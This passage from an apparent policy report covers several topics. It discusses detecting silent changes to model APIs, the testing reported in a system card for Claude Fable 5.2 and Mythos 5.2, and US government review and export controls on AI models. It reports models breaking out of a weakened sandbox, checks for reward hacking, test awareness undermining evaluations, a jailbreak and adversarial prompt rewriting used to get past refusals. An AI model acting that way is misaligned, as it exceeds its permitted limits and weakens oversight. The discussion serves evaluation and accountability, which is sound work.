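A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, gives a more exact record. Changing a single number in the weights would change the hash. Anyone who downloads published weights can calculate the hash and confirm that the copy is intact. For a hosted model, a published hash proves little, because users cannot see which file the company has loaded.

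Secure hardware can close part of that gap by certifying which code and weights a computer is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small open model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, secure mode reduced total output by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word by 16%. Those slowdowns seem bearable, but the result may not carry over to a frontier model spread across many chips. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer are much slower. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same throughout the Claude Code episode, so a company would have to hash the prompt, settings and harness as well.

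### How outsiders detect unannounced changes

Outsiders can also test for changes without the company's help by sending the same prompts at different times and checking statistically whether the answers still come from the same distribution. A single different answer does not prove that the system changed, because a model's wording varies and small differences between computers affect the results.

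The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next token (a word or part of one). In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each an address where a particular provider serves a particular model. They compared average log probabilities in neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged only large, unusual shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that its fixed snapshots are stable. The method also flagged a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure.

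Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 per endpoint a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, supplied log probabilities, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that did not. The researchers also had no confirmed list of changes to compare with their results. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

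A later method needs only the model's text output. A model set to choose the most likely word begins its answer to most prompts the same way every time, but for a few prompts two first words are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for such prompts and used them to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model were going to an entirely different and larger model.

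Other tests check for model substitution, in which a provider charges for one model and runs a cheaper one. The substitute may be a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers distinguished quantised copies from originals with an accuracy of around 50%, the same as guessing. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected quantised copies better than two alternatives did. Honest providers also choose different settings, and a test must not flag those choices as fraud.

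*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses that problem. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all of a provider's answers, such as a change in randomness, then counts individual answers that remain improbable for the claimed model. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of answers, using 200 requests. An adapted version of the rank-based test detected no substitution in the main short-answer comparisons. *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so independent auditors cannot use it on Claude or GPT.

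For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller's responses with those from the developer's own API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, since each model has its own preferences. They tested 240 substitutions among 16 models and report high detection rates with 250 requests, which cost less than five cents per audit for the four models they priced. For some models, the test also flagged a minor change of settings.

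In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check does not prove intent to deceive, and the three resellers may not represent the other 14.

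None of these methods would have reliably detected the Claude Code faults. Probes sent to Anthropic's API would have found nothing, because the faults were not in the API. Probes sent through Claude Code might have detected the new prompt, but a one-word answer would not have revealed the bug that appeared only after an hour's break. Providers can also recognise probes and treat them differently from ordinary requests. A detected change may be harmless or even an improvement, so someone still has to test whether the model does its job.

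### What a useful change record would contain

An entry should let a customer decide whether to rerun its own tests, and let an investigator reconstruct what was running on a given day. The table applies this standard to the April 2026 length limit.

| Contents of an entry | The length limit |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates, products, models and share of users | 16 to 20 April; Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7; share not published |
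| Layer changed, with the exact text or setting | System prompt; text published after removal |
| Hashes or version numbers for weights, prompt and harness | Harness version published with the fix |
| Purpose | Shorter answers |
| Tests, with number of tasks and margin of error | "Multiple weeks" of testing; details not published |
| Task-level regressions | 3% drop on one evaluation; tasks not published |
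| Known limitations, and how to return to the old version | None announced in the April report |

An average can hide task-level regressions, which are tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. If an update fixes 50 tasks out of 1,000 and breaks 50 others, the pass rate stays the same, but a customer who depends on one of the broken tasks is worse off. If the developer grouped the regressions by type, such as long sessions or drug doses, customers would know what to check. The developer should also rerun the failed tasks, because some failures will be due to chance.

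Cost is one objection. At an assumed $1 per task, the unpaired test above costs about $7,500 per evaluation per model, and the paired one about $1,700. A company that changes prompts weekly and supports several models would pay this many times over. But Anthropic has already promised broad tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt, so for those changes most of the extra work is writing up the results. California's SB 53 requires published reports for new and substantially modified models, but for a small change to a default setting, an entry of a few lines is enough.

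Companies also want to keep prompts, training methods and test sets secret. Competitors could copy a good prompt, and published test tasks can end up in training data, which makes later scores meaningless. Secrecy can also protect the model. Cai and colleagues report that several providers restricted an API feature after researchers showed it could expose the model's full output probabilities. Such restrictions also remove evidence that outside auditors could use. A developer could publish the number and type of regressions and show the tasks themselves only to auditors.

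Publishing changes to safety filters carries the greatest risk of helping attackers. If an entry announced that a filter now lets through certain chemistry questions, attackers would know where to try. A developer can delay publishing such details or give them only to auditors, while publishing a hash of the complete entry on the day of the change. If a court later orders the developer to produce the entry, the injured person's lawyers can check it against the hash to see whether anyone has rewritten it.

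## What was tested before Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were released

The system card is the main public record of how a new model was tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with one card for both, because they share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which let the company offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos, which has looser safeguards, have to apply. Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model and who should have access to which of its abilities.

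### What the card contains

The table follows the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a blogger who has written about many such cards.

| Part of the card | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Training | How Anthropic trained the model, with little change from earlier cards |
| Severe risks | Biological threats, automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend |
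| Cybersecurity | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Responses to harmful requests |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of the model as an agent, and prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains planted instructions |
| Alignment | Behaviour in training, in pilot use and in staged scenarios, and studies of the model's internal activity |
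| Model welfare | Whether the model might have interests of its own, including automated interviews with it |

During training, Anthropic checked the model for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. It later recorded the model's behaviour in pilot use and ran an automated audit. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also contributed results on the model's capabilities to the system card, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, contributed results on its alignment. The schedule was fast, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had come out only ten weeks earlier, on 1 September.

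Some results for one version carry over to the other. In June, Anthropic assessed the behaviour of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly, since the two were the same model. That inference is reasonable for tendencies such as deception, which come mostly from the weights, but not for safeguards. As with Fable 5, an older model usually answers the requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers flag: Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Testing Fable as customers use it therefore partly tests those two models. API customers must set up this fallback themselves, so the same request can produce different results in the API and in Anthropic's own apps.

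### Dangerous capabilities

The new model was clearly better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, and somewhat better at designing proteins. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
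| Designing new proteins that bind to a target, in 24 hours | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

CVE Rediscovery covers 1,829 previously published flaws. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 of them, roughly half as many as Mythos 5.1. Some of these flaws may have appeared in the training data, so results on new ones matter too. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in vulnerability scans. Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm, which reported that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Neither report is fully independent, because Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and the other firm is anonymous, but both are consistent with the benchmark results.

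Biology was harder to judge. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Its second threshold, CB-2, concerns help to expert researchers. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

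However, no team using any model has yet produced a report that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed. Graders and participants estimated the time saved by imagining how the work would have gone without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar teams that did not use it.

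### From test results to two levels of access

Most people get Fable rather than Mythos because of the capability results. Anthropic considers the model advanced enough that people could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. Fable's classifiers therefore block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, including penetration testing (where a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses), and most biology research tasks.

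Much of this work is legitimate, so security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos without joining a programme, through Claude Security, a product with the narrow purpose of scanning code for flaws.

The restrictions seem to have little effect on performance in most other work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

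Anthropic also had to show that the safeguards work without blocking too many harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but this can't be judged from the number of blocks. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and the new ones block 450. If those 450 include all 100 dangerous requests, the company has removed 550 false alarms and still blocks every dangerous request that it blocked before. But if the same total includes only 50 of them, half the dangerous requests now get through. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test with requests known to be dangerous.

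How test scores lead to decisions is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic usually decides well, but complains that it gathers a lot of data and then relies on "vibes". Anthropic has not made clear how high a biology result would have put the model over the second threshold. OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, but was similarly unclear about what result would lead it to do so.

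Mowshowitz disagrees outright with another of Anthropic's decisions, that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic decided this even though METR estimated, a few days before the release, that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate covers research across the company, so it doesn't establish how much Mythos 5.2 contributes. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, updated it in 2026 and then judged its own model against it, and an outside check matters most when a company has that much discretion.

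### Why Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment as low

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. One of the tests behind the rating used a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 went beyond the sandbox's limits in 3.1% of scenarios, far less often than Mythos 5 (39%) and about as often as Opus 5.5 (3.3%).

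A low rate in one test would not justify the rating alone. The card updates an existing assessment, and Anthropic set out its fuller argument in August in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and other earlier models. The main steps are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that testing has not revealed.
- Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment that it already knows about.
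- It considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all settings without anyone having noticed.
- A model could be misaligned only in certain settings, which is harder to detect, but Anthropic expects little harm from this as well.
- If a model did have one of these faults, other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe. They include monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Anthropic is less confident here about an unknown fault that affects all settings, and calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

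Four kinds of evidence support the third step: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic describes some of this evidence as making a hidden fault only "somewhat unlikely", yet concludes that such a fault is "very unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. For example, if four checks each have a 30% chance of missing a severe fault, the chance that all four miss it is about 0.8% (0.3⁴) when they are independent, but close to 30% when one cause makes them all fail together.

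Test awareness could be such a cause, since models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. The last step is also less secure because it relies partly on monitoring, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

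Anthropic thinks misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of the models than through customers' use. Its staff can give a model access to research code and computing systems before its public release. Delaying the release of Mythos 5.2 would therefore not have removed the main risk this rating covers. Anthropic has a separate review before it starts using a model internally.

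### Can outsiders check a system card?

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and added a list of corrections two days later. It had labelled some Fable results as Mythos results and given the wrong effort level for Fable's best score on one benchmark. The errors were small, but a reader who relied on a saved copy of the first version would attribute several figures to the wrong model. The dated list shows what changed.

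Researchers can also compare system cards with one another. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were without testing the models, so this kind of comparison can reveal a missing test or a vague method but not a wrong result.

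Outsiders need access to a model to repeat its tests, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how hard this was in June. Nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Fable 5 was available, but its safeguards interfered with ordinary benchmarks. When a classifier flagged a question, testers using the API got a refusal and had to choose between counting it as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 answer. Two careful testers could therefore publish different scores for the same model. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index.

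In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues turned claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 into tests. They looked at three topics: mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software picked out 178 candidate statements, and three researchers read them all and identified 56 safety claims.

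An outsider could test only 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts to the model. Most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that outsiders cannot reproduce. To find prompts for the 29, the researchers chose 97 requests on the three topics from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of 440 unsafe requests. Only 17 claims had at least one prompt that tested what the developer had claimed. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark's self-harm questions while a specific claim about self-harm in its card remained untested.

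A refusal was the wrong thing to look for when testing some of those 17 claims. For example, a harmful answer would support the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". That left nine claims that the benchmark covered and a harmful answer would contradict.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then used software to alter the requests, trying to keep their harmful purpose, and sent each model 1,836 altered prompts. Three automated classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal. They flagged 312 candidate failures, in which a model refused the original request but appeared to comply with the altered one.

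Three researchers checked every candidate for two errors the software could have made. It could have changed the purpose of the request, for instance by turning a demand for help in threatening a colleague into a question about how companies deal with threats, which a model would be right to answer. The classifiers could also have misread the response, for instance by treating a refusal followed by safe advice as compliance. The researchers confirmed only 19 candidates, or 6.1%. Without their checks, the reported number of failures would have been about 16 times as high, and a developer might have tightened its filters to block harmless answers.

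The 19 confirmed failures still contradicted six of the nine claims. They are about 0.5% of the 3,672 responses, which is consistent with both models' high refusal rates. But one real example is enough to contradict a developer's claim that its model does not do something. A claim such as "refuses at least 99% of these requests" would have been more informative and fairer to test.

Some of the six contradictions are open to dispute. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic wrote that the model's tendency to abstain from certain questions "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", referring to a particular benchmark for bias in question answering. Moshood and colleagues counted a response containing offensive terms as a counterexample. The response was a real failure, but Anthropic could reasonably reply that the sentence described its benchmark results and was not a promise about every conversation.

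The true number of failures could also be higher than 19. The researchers checked only the responses that the classifiers had flagged, so they would have missed any harmful answers mislabeled as refusals. They also did not adapt the altered prompts to the models' answers, which a determined attacker would do. All the claims from the GPT-5.5 card concerned harmful and violent content, so the study cannot be used to rank the two companies. It did not cover cybersecurity or biological weapons, the areas in which Fable and Mythos differ most.

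### How much the tests are worth

Testing before release lets developers find faults while they can still act on them. A company that measures a 39% rate of sandbox violations knows what to work on and can rerun the test on the next model to see whether the work succeeded. Capability tests also help developers set safeguards. Without evidence of what the model could do in cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic would have had little basis for deciding which requests Fable should block and who should get access to Mythos.

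A published card also records what the developer knew and claimed on a certain date, so an injured person could later use it to argue that a harm was foreseeable. Moshood and colleagues could test the two companies' claims only because the companies had published them. But precise claims are the easiest to disprove, so a developer worried about lawsuits might write more sentences like the 27 that no outsider could test with prompts.

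Critics object that the developer chooses the tests, the passing score and the results to publish. METR and the UK AI Security Institute partly address this because they have their own methods and reputations. But they depend on the developer for access before release, which most other researchers don't get. It would help if developers stated in advance which results would delay a release or move an ability from Fable to Mythos. Anthropic could still make the wrong decision, but outsiders could check whether it had followed its own policy.

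The tests are also short. Participants in the biology exercise judged what they could have done in 16 hours, whereas a group trying to build a weapon could spend months. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on a problem for days. Testing arguably continues in another form after release, since Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Such monitoring works well for faults that appear gradually and do limited damage, but it is poorly suited to biological weapons because the first success could be a disaster.

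Test conditions differ from ordinary use. Thirty-two participants cannot represent everyone who might misuse a model, and a single benchmark prompt is unlike a long conversation. Pilot use helps because people give the model real work. Artificial tests can be deliberately harder than ordinary use, as the weakened sandbox was. A harmful answer found this way is still a real fault, even if few customers would send the prompt. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a limited set of tests cannot rule out a rare failure. The 3.1% figure is useful for comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5, but it does not predict how often Mythos 5.2 would exceed its limits in a customer's systems.

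## United States government review of models before release in 2026

Anthropic made its own decision to release Mythos 5.2, based mostly on tests it had chosen. During 2026 the US government became more involved in such decisions. It had arranged access to some unreleased models as early as 2024. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to make Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using.

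### The voluntary testing agreements

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding.

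The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing in updated form.

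CAISI looks mainly for abilities that matter to national security. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

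Little of this work is public. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but its May announcement did not name the models tested in the 40 evaluations, give the results or describe any changes that developers made in response. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers. People outside government therefore learn about the tests mainly from the companies, which have an interest in presenting the results favorably.

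The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), the centre had by then been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

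Pressure for a formal review grew after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. According to an article in Just Security, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug". Others feared that a review would slow American companies in their race with China. Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May a few hours before it was due to start, after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a weaker version that cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30.

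The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
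2. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask about a model while they are still working on it.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access should help these organisations to protect critical infrastructure.

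The section's final clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models.

Many reports shorten their description of the third step. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes it as a preview before release "to the public". If a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the order allows government access from 2 August, 30 days before the banks get it. Counting back from the public release would delay that access until 1 September, too late to discuss whether the banks should have the model. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government its model two days before the banks got it would still be within the order's terms.

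Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training models on the test questions and attackers from learning which techniques worry the NSA. But the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside government can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. The research centres do not need the developers' money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, so their involvement would make the review more independent of the companies than of the government.

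The order covers only cyber abilities, so the review would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's lost reasoning. It would also miss a model that could help make a biological weapon but had only modest cyber abilities. The order also has no rule for changes made after the government has examined a model, such as a weight update or a looser filter. CAISI's agreements at least allow assessments after release.

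The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, that the threshold may leave out important models, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Government systems that store sensitive details about many frontier models could also attract attackers. The order provides no new money for this work.

The licensing clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

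### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

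In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

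Sacks gave a very different account from Anthropic's, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the facts "murky" three days after the letter.

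The disagreement was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks in every company's models and thought that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a withdrawal, no frontier developer could release anything. The government could reply that even a narrow jailbreak is intolerable if the ability it unlocks is dangerous enough. An agreed threshold would have helped to settle the disagreement, but the new benchmark was not due until August.

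A longer test period might not have prevented the dispute either. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A review before release can reduce the number of surprises afterwards, but officials still need a procedure for deciding how to respond when one occurs.

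Politics made the government's motives hard to judge. The administration was already in court over its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the export order to celebrate the Pentagon's break with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, and even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical article from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

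On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work done before the controls were lifted as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had added safeguards against the reported technique and promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The executive order does not require any developer to make these promises. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

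### Is using a model abroad an export?

Export law normally controls goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a certain export. The department can impose such a requirement immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein thought the framework was plausible on its face, though nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

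Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to compare it with the rules it relied on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the order did not fit those rules well. One rule concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would support. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

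A harder question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States, which the law calls a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count as releasing technology in this sense. An ordinary user in Paris or Chicago sends prompts to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back, but never receives the weights.

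The Commerce Department's past practice weighs against treating remote use as an export. The department has classified cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release unless the technology itself is revealed. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

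The government has two replies. The first is that access to a model could in time transfer much of what makes it valuable through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds that someone can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs.

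The second reply, which Rozenshtein raised, is that individual answers are exports. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be controlled technology. This argument is stronger because the user does receive the answer. But it would support limits on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign users, including those with harmless requests. To defend the full ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate controlled answers from harmless ones, and the parties disputed this point.

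A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government may be able to argue that there is nothing left for a court to decide. However, Commerce reserved the power to reimpose the controls, which counts against that argument.

### GPT-5.6, the secret framework and the British testers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It had already shown officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as soon as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

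This resembled the process in the executive order, with early access for the government and then for a group of trusted partners, but the agencies had not finished designing that process. The government also asked OpenAI to delay the public release, which the executive order does not mention. The request was not legally binding, so OpenAI could have refused. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models overnight, so its consent is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

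On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures used in the tests or when companies would start using the framework. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, an official said that the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. Publishing the timetable, the companies' rights and the criteria for trusted partners would not reveal any test questions.

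In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

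In September the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release, but it dropped the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) is a Reuters report of the reversal, based on reporting by the Telegraph. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

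The request would have removed one of the few outside checks available for a system card. The American benchmark measures hacking ability, while the British institute also studies alignment, as it did for the Mythos 5.2 card. The United States had planned to work with the British testers since 2024, and the administration did not publish a security case for stopping, though a government may have good reasons to limit foreign access to a dangerous model.

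### Who should be able to stop a release

The administration's stated policy is still that companies should mostly police themselves. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to adopt internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. He expected law enforcement agencies to deal with people who misused the models. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six.

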